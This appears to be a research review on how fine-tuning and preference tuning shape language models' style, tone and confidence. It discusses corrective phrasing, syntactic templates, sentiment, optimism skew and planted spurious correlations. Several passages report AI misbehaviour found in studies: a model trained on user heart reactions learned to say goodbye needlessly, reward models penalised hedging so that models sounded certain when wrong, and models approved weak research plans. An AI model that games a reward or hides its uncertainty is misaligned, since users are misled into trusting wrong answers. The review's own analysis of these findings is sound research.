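The most direct test in the same paper does not support the conjecture. Tülu 3 8B is an open model whose developers released versions from three successive stages: after SFT, after DPO, and after a final round of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers had each version write papers from 100 of the same titles and abstracts. They left out nine source papers for which they lacked usable text from every model, and obtained these results for the first drafts:

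| Writer | Uses per 1,000 words, 2019 titles | Uses per 1,000 words, 2026 titles | Papers with the phrase (of 91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.07 | 1.11 | 53 |
| After SFT | 0.04 | 0.44 | 14 |
| After DPO | 0.09 | 0.22 | 18 |
| Final model | 0.04 | 0.21 | 16 |

The phrase was no more frequent in the final model than after SFT, and for 2026 titles its rate halved. These rates are based on few uses because the papers averaged only about 1,250 to 1,650 words, although the prompt asked for 6,400. Over all 100 papers, the three versions used the phrase 23, 21 and 26 times. These counts are too low to rule out a small increase, but they do rule out a large one. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, the final model would have used the phrase about 280 times.

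Preference tuning therefore does not always produce the habit, and neither does reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The latter did not raise the rate of "rather than" or "X, not Y" here, although Eryk Salvaggio proposes that it causes the related pattern "it's not X, it's Y".

The conjecture could still hold for models trained on other preferences. In Tülu 3's own preference data, the odds ratio was only 1.09 for "rather than" and 0.90 for "X, not Y", so little in the data would lead DPO to increase either. With β at 0.1, a ratio of 1.09 would multiply the odds of an answer containing "rather than" by 2.4, while HelpSteer2's ratio would multiply them by 23. Running DPO on HelpSteer2 from the same starting point would be a stronger test. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect the preference data and training objectives of the commercial models, which outsiders can't inspect.

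The comparison doesn't include the base model, so it can't show what SFT contributed. The models with low rates, GPT-4o and Tülu 3, date from around 2024, while those with high rates are from 2025 and 2026. Anything that changed in between could explain the difference, including example answers written by other models or newer pretraining text in which the phrase was already common.

### Overuse in speeches, underuse in informal answers

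A model might also overuse such a construction in one kind of text and underuse it in another. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia tested this for epanorthosis, a figure of speech in which a speaker makes a statement and immediately corrects it, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." He had three Claude models write texts in eight genres and compared them with human texts in seven of those genres, counting emphatic corrections per 10,000 words. The models used 33.5 in speeches, compared with 14.9 for people, but 1.3 in informal answers to questions, compared with 8.2 for people. The differences in encyclopedic text, journalism, abstracts, fiction and argumentative essays were not significant.

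The evidence is weak. Neither difference remains significant after adjustment for seven comparisons, and the human speeches came from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The program that counted the corrections may also have miscounted them. When Boggia and a second annotator checked an Italian version by hand, 82% of its matches in model text were real corrections, but only 17% of those in human text were. He did not check the English version. If it made errors at the same rates, the adjusted figures for model and human text would be about 27 against 2.5 in speeches, and 1.1 against 1.4 in informal answers. The models' overuse in speeches would then be much larger, and most of their underuse in informal answers would disappear.

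Boggia also tried to remove the figure by further training, which is close to the third test (whether editing the data changes the feature). He trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, an already tuned open model, on 797 plain answers. The rate in its Italian texts fell from 75.4 to 1.7 per 10,000 words, well below human rates of about 12 to 14. An earlier attempt used DPO on 570 pairs in which the plain answer was preferred, and the rate rose from 60.3 to 68.9. So a small set of example answers can nearly remove the figure, although this doesn't show which data the model learned it from.

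### How the habits change between versions

Em dashes were once the best-known sign of AI writing, but they have become rare in some newer models. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that when prompts told models to avoid em dashes, GPT-4.1 still used 9.10 per 1,000 words, while the later GPT-5.4 used 0.29. Models from other companies ranged from 5.41 for DeepSeek V3 to none for Llama. The paper attributes these differences to post-training as a whole, because pretraining on similar text should have produced more uniform rates.

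*AI Tells* (2026), by Druck and two colleagues at the marketing firm Graphite, compared 10,000 human web articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles that nine models wrote on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, used em dashes 88% less often than people did, but it used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not simply" about 12 times as often. According to Zamaraeva and colleagues, the Graphite study shows that such phrases have become more common in recent models, and they report the same pattern in the papers they had GPT-4o and its successors write. Graphite has a commercial interest in the subject, but it has published its data.

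For *How to spot AI writing* (July 2026), which the Hindustan Times republished, The Economist had four chatbots write versions of its own articles from summaries. ChatGPT likewise used far fewer em dashes than human writers, and only Claude used more. Both used constructions such as "not X but Y", "not only X but also Y" and groups of three more often than people did. The Economist gives no earlier figures for these constructions, so its comparison confirms that the two chatbots overuse them but not that their use has increased.

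*Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) reports that negative contractions such as "isn't" and "don't" also increased, from 97 per million words in text from 2024 models to 3,139 in text from 2026 models. A different kind of contraction was the most frequent in most of the models, and it rose by only 40%.

The Economist concluded that AI writing becomes more like human prose with every update. Druck and his colleagues found this for Claude, whose word frequencies moved closer to those of people between Opus 4 and Opus 5. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was further from human writing than its earlier GPT-4.1. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol shared only 45% of the words and phrases that at least one of them overused. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. We can't tell from these studies whether the fall in em dashes helped cause the rise in corrective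 phrasing, because none of them trained the same model with and without a correction for dashes.

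## Repeated grammar in base models and their tuned versions

The research on "rather than" started with a phrase that had already annoyed readers. Researchers can also search for repeated grammar without choosing a phrase first, by using a program that labels every word with its part of speech. Studies of this kind mostly find that tuned models repeat grammatical patterns more than people do. Few of them compare a tuned model with its own base model, and those few have mixed results.

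### Syntactic templates

A syntactic template is a sequence of part-of-speech tags that recurs across many texts. For example, the phrase "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" has the tags

DT JJ NN IN DT JJ NN

where DT stands for a determiner such as "a" or "the", JJ for an adjective, NN for a singular noun and IN for a preposition. "A humorous insight into the perceived class" has the same tags, although the two phrases share only the word "a". A search for repeated wording would miss the resemblance.

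Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, used templates to compare nine tuned models with human writers. They tagged all the texts from one source, such as 500 summaries by one model, and kept the 100 most frequent tag sequences of a given length. They then calculated the share of texts that contained at least one of these templates. Because a longer text has more chances to contain one, they also counted templates per word. For templates of six tags, the results were as follows:

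| | Film reviews | News | Medical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries with a template | 46.4% | 36.0% | 83.3% |
| Model summaries with a template | 89.2–99.6% | 83.2–97.4% | 67.0–99.7% |
| Templates per 100 words, human | 4.0 | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| Templates per 100 words, models | 4.1–15.1 | 2.4–4.2 | 1.1–5.2 |

The paper's main comparison for films is 95% for models against 38% for people, but the human figure averages the summaries with the reviews they summarise. Counts per word show a smaller difference overall. In the news summaries, every model used more templates per word than people did. In the film summaries, OLMo and GPT-4o barely differed from people, while Llama 3 70B used almost four times as many templates per word. In the medical summaries, people used more templates per word than seven of the nine models, probably because reviews of medical evidence follow a fixed form.

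OLMo's use of templates seems to depend more on the task than on the sampling settings. When Shaib and colleagues varied those settings, the share of film summaries with a template stayed between 95.8% and 97.8%. When OLMo wrote without a prompt, the rate was 71% to 77% with random sampling.

### Templates in the pretraining data

OLMo's pretraining data, Dolma, is public, so Shaib and colleagues could check whether the model's templates were in the data it was trained on before tuning. They tagged 10 billion tokens of Dolma and listed the 50,000 most common sequences of six tags. The list contained 75% of OLMo's templates but only 34% of randomly chosen sequences that were not templates. (The paper's abstract gives nearly the same figures but attributes the second to human-written text.) Among the sequences on the list, the median rank was about 338 for templates and 9,651 for the others.

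OLMo also learned these patterns early. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, it predicted text that matched the templates better than other text, with perplexities of about 200 and 500 respectively. When the researchers gave the model the openings of passages that are very common in Dolma, it continued 5.3% of them word for word and 6.4% tag for tag. Some of the continuations that matched only in their tags kept the original grammar but changed a number or used synonyms.

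These findings support the main alternative to a fine-tuning explanation, which is that the repeated patterns come from pretraining. But the 75% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Shaib and colleagues chose the templates for being frequent, and the frequent patterns in almost any English text are likely to be among the 50,000 most common in Dolma. They did not choose the random sequences for frequency, so the most frequent patterns in human film reviews would be a fairer comparison.

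Finding a template in Dolma shows where OLMo could have learned it, but not how often the model used it before tuning. A base model might use a pattern in 20% of its summaries and the tuned version in 60%, and a search of Dolma would not reveal the increase. Shaib and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models but not their base versions, so their study doesn't show whether tuning made OLMo use its templates more often.

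### Longer and more uniform sentences in news text

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos et al., 2026) compared six base models from 2023 with six tuned models run in 2025. Each model wrote opening paragraphs for New York Times articles, given each article's headline and first three words. The researchers analysed these paragraphs with the English Resource Grammar, a detailed set of rules handwritten by linguists. It identifies the constructions in a sentence and assigns each word a lexical type, a narrow grammatical category such as "transitive verb with a noun phrase as its object".

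They measured variety with the Shannon index,

H = − Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of all constructions that belong to type i. A text that used four constructions equally often would score 1.39. If one of the four made up 85% of the total and the others 5% each, the score would fall to 0.59.

People used the most varied constructions in both periods, and the tuned models used less varied constructions than the base models did. The drop in lexical types was larger. The base models had been more varied than people in this respect, but the tuned models were less varied than either. Sentence length changed as well:

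| Writers | Tokens per sentence | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | Fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 2023 | 22.3 | 33% | 13% |
| Base models, 2023 | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39% | 10–13% |
| New York Times, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% | 12% |
| Tuned models, 2025 | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4% | 2% |

The tuned models' longer sentences were not more complex. Among sentences of 31 to 35 tokens, the grammar program took 13 seconds on average to analyse a human sentence from 2025 and 8 to 10 seconds to analyse one by a tuned model. The tuned models often lengthened sentences with modifiers, paired nouns and trailing clauses such as "killing all on board".

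Human news prose hardly changed between the two periods, so a change in journalism can't explain the models' shift. But the study did not compare base and tuned versions of the same models. The closest match is Mistral 7B, whose sentences grew from 18.4 tokens in the 2023 base model to 25.9 in a later tuned version, while short sentences fell from 38% to 4%. Even here the prompts differed, because the base models continued the text while the tuned models received instructions to write as a professional journalist and to produce one paragraph of, for example, two or three sentences. Suggesting a number of sentences may well encourage long ones.

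There may also be a good reason why the tuned models wrote more uniformly. GPT-4o produced very few quotations, and Gude and colleagues suspect that its developers trained it to avoid making things up. Quotations in news articles are often short and contain words such as "I" and "we", which were typical of the 2023 base models. A model given only a headline would have to invent its quotations, so leaving them out makes its writing less varied but more honest.

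### A benchmark of style across genres

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, had models continue existing texts, which controls for topic and genre better than a headline does. They took British texts from many genres, gave a model the first 500 words and compared its continuation with the rest of the original. A program counted 67 grammatical features and combined them into six dimensions, such as narrative against non-narrative. On each dimension, a model's score is

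score = average of (human continuation − model continuation) / standard error of (human continuation − human opening)

The divisor is needed because a person's style also shifts within a text, more on some dimensions than others. A model's overall distance from human writing is the square root of the sum of its six squared scores.

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human writing. Its overall distance from the human texts was similar to the distance between the first and second parts of those texts. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also came close. Most other models moved towards dense, informational prose and spelled out references that human authors had left to context.

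Llama 3.1 405B is the only model in the benchmark with both a true base version and a tuned one, and the base version did better. However, the tuned version failed completely on some texts, which all received nearly the same extreme scores. Its average therefore reflects both a general change in style and these failures, and Milička and colleagues do not separate the two.

The tuned models also needed a system prompt telling them to continue in the same style, because otherwise they tended to summarise or evaluate the text. System prompts can have a large effect on style. With the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in 2023, GPT-3.5 wrote more like several versions of GPT-4 than like itself with a short prompt. So part of the difference between the two Llama versions could come from the instruction.

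### Grammar shared with the previous speaker

*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) is the largest comparison of base models with their own tuned versions. It covers eight pairs of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models took over one speaker's part in 707 everyday conversations between people, and Eberstadt measured how much grammar each response shared with the human turn just before it.

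The unit of comparison is a grammatical rule. For example, "The reader reviewed the paper" uses one rule that forms a sentence from a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and another that forms a noun phrase from a determiner and a noun. Base models reused between 14.4% and 16.7% of the rules in the previous turn, and tuned models between 18.9% and 25.7%. The rate rose from base to tuned model in all eight pairs, by 2.2 to 9.4 percentage points. If tuning had no effect and the rate were equally likely to rise or fall in each pair, the chance of all eight moving in the same direction would be 1 in 128.

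The tuned models shared more grammatical rules with the person they were talking to because their responses contained more kinds of rules, not because tuning taught them to copy. This variety gave them more chances to match any turn, and they also shared more rules with random turns from other conversations, which they had never seen. Before correcting for the variety of rules, Eberstadt found that tuning multiplied the odds of reusing a rule by 1.56. Among responses with the same number of different rules, tuning multiplied the odds by 0.60, which would lower a 16% chance to about 10%.

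Tuning increased the number of grammar rules in a response and reduced the tendency to copy the previous speaker's grammar. With the number of rules held constant, every base model reused more of that grammar than people did. Tuning brought the models closer to human behaviour, and three of the tuned Gemma models could not be distinguished from people on this measure. The evidence comes from short dialogues written for learners of English, with responses limited to 40 tokens, so longer conversations might give a different result.

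### Base models with the same habits

A small test in *The Last Fingerprint* suggests that fine-tuning is not the source of surface habits in general, because the base model showed more of them than its tuned version. The base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B each wrote ten essays. Headings, bullet points and other formatting marks fell from 28 in the base model's essays to 5 in the tuned model's, and em dashes fell from four to none.

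The result for dashes could easily be chance. If both versions used dashes at the same rate, all four dashes would appear in the base model's essays about one time in 20. The drop in formatting is larger, though a few long lists could account for much of it. Other studies, on lists and bold text, found that preference tuning increased formatting, so whether tuning adds or removes it seems to depend on the developer's data and rewards. *The Last Fingerprint* similarly suggests that models pick up the habit in pretraining and that later training strengthens or weakens it.

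Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, goes further and argues that tuning is not the cause. He had 13 models write 1,000 texts each and measured 24 features, including headers, semicolons and phrases such as "in conclusion". For each feature he calculated an amplification ratio, which is its frequency in the model's text divided by its frequency in a large sample of pretraining data. In all five base models, most features were at least 10% more or less common than in that sample.

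Four of the base models had a tuned counterpart:

| Model | Mean ratio, base | Mean ratio, tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

None of the differences is significant, and Mahapatra concludes that tuning does not make the problem worse. That conclusion is too strong, because the mean ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs, and a test on only 24 features of very unequal size could easily miss a real effect. The Mistral pair also combined different versions of the model. However, tuning slightly lowered the average for Llama 3.1 8B, which agrees with *The Last Fingerprint*.

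Base models differ from the sample for at least two possible reasons that do not involve tuning. One is that all of Mahapatra's prompts asked for essays on subjects such as remote work and renewable energy, whereas the pretraining data include many kinds of documents. An essay by a person would also contain more headings and more uses of "in conclusion" than an average web document. Mahapatra considers this mismatch the main source of the extreme ratios.

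Newer base models may also have learned from text that earlier chatbots wrote. Milička and colleagues raise this possibility for Llama and Mistral, and value davinci-002 for being free of such text. Training on chatbot text could explain why the highest ratio for "delve into" came from a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, which used the phrase 178 times as often as it appears in the Pile, a data set from before ChatGPT. If so, a recent base model already has some patterns that tuning introduced in earlier models, and comparing it with its tuned version will understate the effect of tuning.

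### Ratios of thousands of per cent

Mahapatra reports that the tuned OLMo model used headers at 209,675% of their frequency in human text. The figure is so high because headers were almost absent from the Dolma sample, where they made up 0.000042% of tokens, or about 0.4 per million. If the sample had about 30 million tokens, like the one Mahapatra took from the Pile, it contained only about 13 headers. A different sample might have had half as many, which would have doubled the ratio.

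Multiplying the ratio by the frequency in Dolma gives the model's actual rate:

2,096.75 × 0.000042% ≈ 0.088%, or about 0.9 headers per 1,000 tokens

That is less than one header in a text of the maximum length. In the Pile, headers made up 0.034% of tokens, about 800 times their share in Dolma. Measured against the Pile, the same output would have a ratio of 2.6. Headers are more frequent in the model's output than in either sample, but the size of the ratio depends mostly on the choice of sample.

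Mahapatra reports that the 13 models used headers at 16,853% of the human frequency on average, but the tuned OLMo model alone accounts for 96% of that figure, and the other twelve average about 780%. Headers also make up more than four fifths of the tuned OLMo model's mean over all features, so they are the main reason that mean rose from 8.1 to 104.6.

The averages can also hide differences, because a ratio can rise without limit but never fall below zero. A model that used one feature ten times too often and never used nine others would have a perfect mean ratio of 1. Mahapatra trained a small model with a penalty against predictable output and reports that its mean of 0.78 is closer to 1 than that of any commercial model he tested. But the model never used many of the features, and it was far worse at predicting human writing, with a perplexity on real text of 787, compared with 48 for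 the same model without the penalty. Reporting counts per thousand words alongside the ratio would reveal such problems.

### Typicality bias

Tuning can make a pattern learned in pretraining more frequent. One proposed mechanism is typicality bias, human raters' tendency to prefer familiar text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that the researchers who named this bias in 2025 partly attributed the narrower range of tuned models' writing to it.

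The formula for the best policy shows how the mechanism could work. Suppose that raters give each answer a bonus of α × log(reference(y | x)), which is higher for answers that the reference model finds more probable. The best policy is then proportional to

reference(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality / β)

If the reference model uses two equally good phrasings 60% and 40% of the time, then with α at 0.2 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 3, and the tuned model uses the more common phrasing 77% of the time. This has the same effect as sampling at a low temperature, but training makes it permanent. It can happen even if no rater likes that phrasing and none of its features are common in the tuning data. If this is right, Shaib and colleagues could be correct that templates come from pretraining, and tuning could still be why models use them so often.

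The mechanism works through preferences, so preference tuning should reduce variety more than SFT does. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO, a preference-tuning method, lowered it. After tuning, all of a model's answers to the same question had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. But these percentages measure repeated content rather than repeated grammar, and developers may want consistent answers to factual questions.

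*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, a way around the loss of variety. The user asks the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If this restores variety without retraining, the tuned model must still be able to produce the less typical answers.

A preference for familiar text doesn't explain every habit of tuned models. One such habit is the use of "delves", which was already rare in biomedical abstracts, so a bonus for familiar wording should have made it rarer. Tuned models also may not acquire the preference themselves. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* reports that post-training made models' writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing when they acted as judges.

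## Sentiment: whether tuning makes text more positive

There is only weak evidence that tuning generally makes text more positive. Chatbots do have a reputation for cheerfulness, and a plausible explanation is that the people who rate their answers prefer a positive tone. However, preference tuning made text more positive in some experiments and more neutral in another. Tuning also changes the probabilities that models give to good and bad outcomes, but in no consistent direction. There is better evidence that preference tuning has the narrower effect of discouraging models from expressing doubt.

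A model can write in a positive tone without making an optimistic judgement. For example, it can write "You've prepared well, so enjoy the interview" and still put the chance of a job offer at 20%. Sycophancy differs from both, since a model that agrees with a writer who calls her own novel worthless is neither cheerful nor optimistic.

### Early observations of tone

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic asked RLHF models and plain language models to finish sentences about people of different races and religions, such as "The Atheist man was very". They scored the results with DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The RLHF models wrote much more positively about all the groups than the plain models did.

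This result passes the second test (more of the feature than in the model before tuning), but only for one kind of prompt and for models that are now several generations old. The classifier was unreliable. It gave a score near zero to a sentence about an atheist who was sceptical of dogma and based his ethics on reason, a score the researchers themselves found questionable. Part of Anthropic's preference data was also meant to make the models less harmful. Such training should remove hostile remarks about a religion, so more positive sentences on this subject don't show that the models had become more positive in general.

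Later studies found that chatbots write happier stories than people do. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024), 13.0% of GPT-4's stories had plots in which things steadily improve, compared with 4.4% of human stories. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5's stories were more positive than human stories and varied less in tone. In *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025), characters had more positive relationships in model-written stories than in human ones. Because these studies compare models with human writers, they can't separate the effect of tuning from that of pretraining. The first paper offers RLHF only as a possible explanation.

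### Training on heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to tracing tone from the training data to a model's output. The researchers work at Meta, whose Meta AI chatbot lets users attach a heart to a message. About 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which messages would get a heart, using a million conversations, including 100,000 with a heart. They read the messages with hearts and found that many were encouraging or ended the conversation warmly, while others were factual answers that seemed correct.

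They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 70B chat model. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), and differed only in the weight of the heart reward.

| Weight of the heart reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Change in length | – | +1% | −2% |
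| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A sentiment classifier rated the text as more positive after training on hearts, and the researchers noticed more exclamation marks. The three versions differed only in the weight of one reward, so that reward must have caused the change. The effect on users was small in absolute terms, since the 28% increase in hearts was about 28 more per 100,000 responses.

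The model also learned to say goodbye. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. After training, the model sometimes ended a conversation with a user who had just greeted it. The version with the highest weight repeatedly said "bye" to a user who was typing gibberish. This is overfitting in the strict sense, because the model said goodbye when nothing in the conversation called for it.

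The evidence for tone is less complete. The researchers judged the tone of the training messages by reading them, so there is no measurement to compare with the output. Their starting model had already been through preference tuning. The third test requires editing the data, but they changed the weight of a reward instead. It is also unclear whether the cheerfulness is a fault, since hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a warm tone is probably welcome.

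### Drift towards neutral

Tuning can also make text less emotional. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports that RLHF reduced the variance of sentiment in summaries by 30% to 40% compared with SFT, so the summaries were more alike in tone. The effect was stronger in Finnish and Hungarian, which express some emotional meaning through word endings.

The drift towards neutral was stronger at higher values of β. A higher β normally means a stronger KL penalty, which should weaken any effect of the reward. Unless the paper uses β differently, part of the drift may have a cause other than the reward.

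*Lost Before Translation* (2026) studied how emotion changes as AI models pass a text to one another. On a scale from about 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), texts expressing disgust rose from 1.01 to 4.09 by step 100, and angry texts rose from 1.28 to 2.24. Joyful texts fell only from 7.00 to 6.81. Texts that start at either end of the scale can only move towards the middle, but the negative ones moved much further. So text can become more positive on average by losing negative emotion, without any of it becoming cheerful. These figures do not show whether tuning caused the change.

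### OptimismBench

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested whether models are optimistic in their judgements. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked each model for the probability that the student passes and, separately, for the probability that the student does not pass. From the two answers, in per cent, they calculated

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

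Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimistic and a negative skew pessimistic; a consistent model has a skew of zero. Of the 16 chat models, 14 were optimistic and the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were pessimistic. When a scenario stated the actual odds, the models repeated them, so the skew was zero.

To find out what tuning contributes, they compared eleven base models with their own chat versions:

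| Model | Base skew | Chat skew | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
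| Qwen3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

The skew rose in five pairs and fell in six, so the results show no general rise in optimism. The direction of the change was the same within each family, and Cho and Koshiyama conclude from this that it depends on how the developer does post-training. They also say that tuning amplified optimism in Llama and "compresses bias" in Qwen, but the table supports neither description well. Three of the four Llama base models had a negative skew, so they had no optimism to amplify, and two of the Qwen models moved further from zero.

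Three of the comparisons are weak because the base models often failed to answer in the required format. Only 58% to 63% of the answers from the two Llama 3.1 base models were usable, and only 10.6% from the Mistral base model. The usable answers may not be typical of the rest. Among the other eight pairs, the skew rose in three and fell in five, so the result is still mixed without the weak comparisons.

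A more serious problem is that the skew does not measure optimism. The formula is the same as

skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

which treats success and failure alike. A model that gives success 70% and failure 50% has a skew of +20, and so does a model that gives success 50% and failure 70%. A model that expects every venture to succeed with a probability of 95% has a skew of zero, as long as it gives failure 5%. A positive skew therefore means that a model overestimates whichever outcome the question mentions. The tuned Gemma model's two estimates added up to 136% on average, which may reflect a tendency to say yes.

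Cho and Koshiyama class Claude Haiku 4.5 as optimistic, with a skew of +6.1, although it gave bad outcomes a higher average probability (56.4%) than good ones (49.8%). They acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini has a positive skew because it overestimates both outcomes, but still count it as optimistic. The eleven pairs show that tuning can change a model's probability estimates considerably, but they don't show which models came to expect better outcomes.

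Cho and Koshiyama also tried to rule out sycophancy by making the scenarios about "you" or a friend instead of a stranger. This changed the skew by less than two points in the two models they tested. But nobody in these scenarios stated an opinion for the models to agree with.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 plans for machine learning research, using conference reviewers' scores to decide which plans were sound. On average, the models approved 74.0% of the weak plans. The reviewers had seen the full papers with results, but the error rate was still 64.8% on a subset of plans that experts had judged without the results. A Qwen3.5 base model and its instruction-tuned version rejected almost the same share of the weak plans, 19.0% and 19.2%, so in this one pair the leniency was already present before tuning.

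### Expressions of doubt

Researchers have also inspected the preference data for how certain an answer sounds, another feature related to tone. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) prompted models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families to express their level of certainty, and compared their use of "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and "strengtheners", such as "I'm 100% certain". The base models used more weakeners than strengtheners, but the RLHF models used more strengtheners. The GPT-3 model that had only undergone SFT still resembled the base model, which suggests the change came from preference tuning.

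They then examined an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project and the preference data used to train it:

| | Plain statement | Strengthener | Weakener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward score | 4.03 | 0.82 | −1.86 |
| Share of preferred texts containing it | – | 2.72% | 4.47% |
| Share of rejected texts containing it | – | 2.95% | 5.02% |

Weakeners and strengtheners were both slightly more common in rejected texts. The researchers concluded that raters are biased against uncertainty but have no preference for certainty. In a direct comparison, raters preferred texts with weakeners 8% less often than texts with strengtheners.

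The reward model's penalty for weakeners is much larger than the preference in the data. Raters preferred 47% of the texts with a weakener to the other text in their pair. The reward model's gap of 5.89 points between a plain statement and a weakener means, by the Bradley-Terry formula, that the plain statement would win 99.7% of the time. Some of this gap may come from the test, which used openings such as "I think it's" with no answer after them. Raters may also have rejected some of the hedged texts because they were wrong or said little.

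*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by using complete answers known to be right or wrong. It compared "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …", followed by the same answer. Five reward models, including some of the best available, all scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Hedging the right answer reduced their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

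The researchers reduced this bias without retraining the reward models. They estimated the direction in which a reward model's internal states differ between hedged and direct answers, then removed it, much as BIASREDUCER does for other features. Afterwards, the reward models preferred direct answers when they ranked the right answer to a question first, and hedged answers when they did not. So the reward models contained some information about when doubt was appropriate, but their general bias against hedging had outweighed it.

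The fourth test looks for the harm this bias can do. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer and asked whether they would rely on it. People relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that began with an expression of certainty. When an answer began with an expression of uncertainty, they chose to look up the answer themselves about 90% of the time. A model that leaves out expressions of uncertainty will therefore sound certain to most readers, even when it is wrong. In the researchers' tests of nine chat models, only 53% of the answers with expressions of certainty were correct.

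Neither study ran the third test. Zhou and colleagues suggest swapping some labels in the preference data, but warn that this could introduce new biases.

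## Training sets with a planted correlation

Researchers get the cleanest evidence about a spurious correlation when they put it into the training data themselves. They choose a surface feature, build or edit a training set so that the feature predicts the right answer, and fine-tune a model on it. They then test the model on examples where the feature is absent or points to the wrong answer. They know what the data contain, so they don't have to infer it from a chatbot's output, as researchers did with "delve".

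### The two-by-two design

Suppose a model has to learn whether a restaurant review is positive. In the training set, every positive review mentions "ambiance" and no negative review does. Sorting all possible reviews by both properties gives four groups:

| | Mentions "ambiance" | Does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | training | test |
| Negative review | test | training |

A model that recognises praise and a model that only looks for the word "ambiance" give the same answers in the two training groups, so they have the same training loss. In the test groups, the first model gets everything right and the second gets everything wrong.

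The two training groups alone don't determine which feature the model will use. Models tend to use the one that is easier for them to detect. They usually use a property that shows in almost every word, such as the language of a text, rather than one that takes judgement, such as whether the text is true. This can be described by giving each feature a strength and using the difference in strength in the Bradley-Terry formula in place of a difference in reward. If "ambiance" had a strength of 3 and praise a strength of 1, the model would go by the word in 88% of the test cases.

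If the word matches the sentiment in only 90% of the training reviews, however, a model that uses the word alone can lower its average loss from 0.693 to 0.325 at best, while a model that recognises praise can bring it close to zero. The exceptions therefore make training favour the intended feature, as long as the model can learn it. The counterfactual pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues added to preference data work the same way.

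Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, used a set of reviews with a planted correlation. Reviews that mentioned "ambiance" tended to have sentiment scores of 3 or 4 in the training data, and the relationship was reversed in the test data. They tested whether a model that had learned this correlation would lose it through consistency training, which trains a model to give consistent answers. In one version, the model writes three answers to each prompt and is then trained on the one to which it assigns the highest probability.

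Across seven such methods, the planted link stayed about as strong as before. This makes sense because a model that always treats "ambiance" as a good sign is already consistent, and its own answers contain nothing that would correct it. Africa and Mani left out runs in which the first round of training didn't produce the fault, so their results don't show how often fine-tuning picks up such a link.

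Other researchers have planted a correlation between sentence structure and subject matter in training sets. Using the same prompt wording in every training example can create a similar problem by accident.

### Planted words, dates and answer ranges

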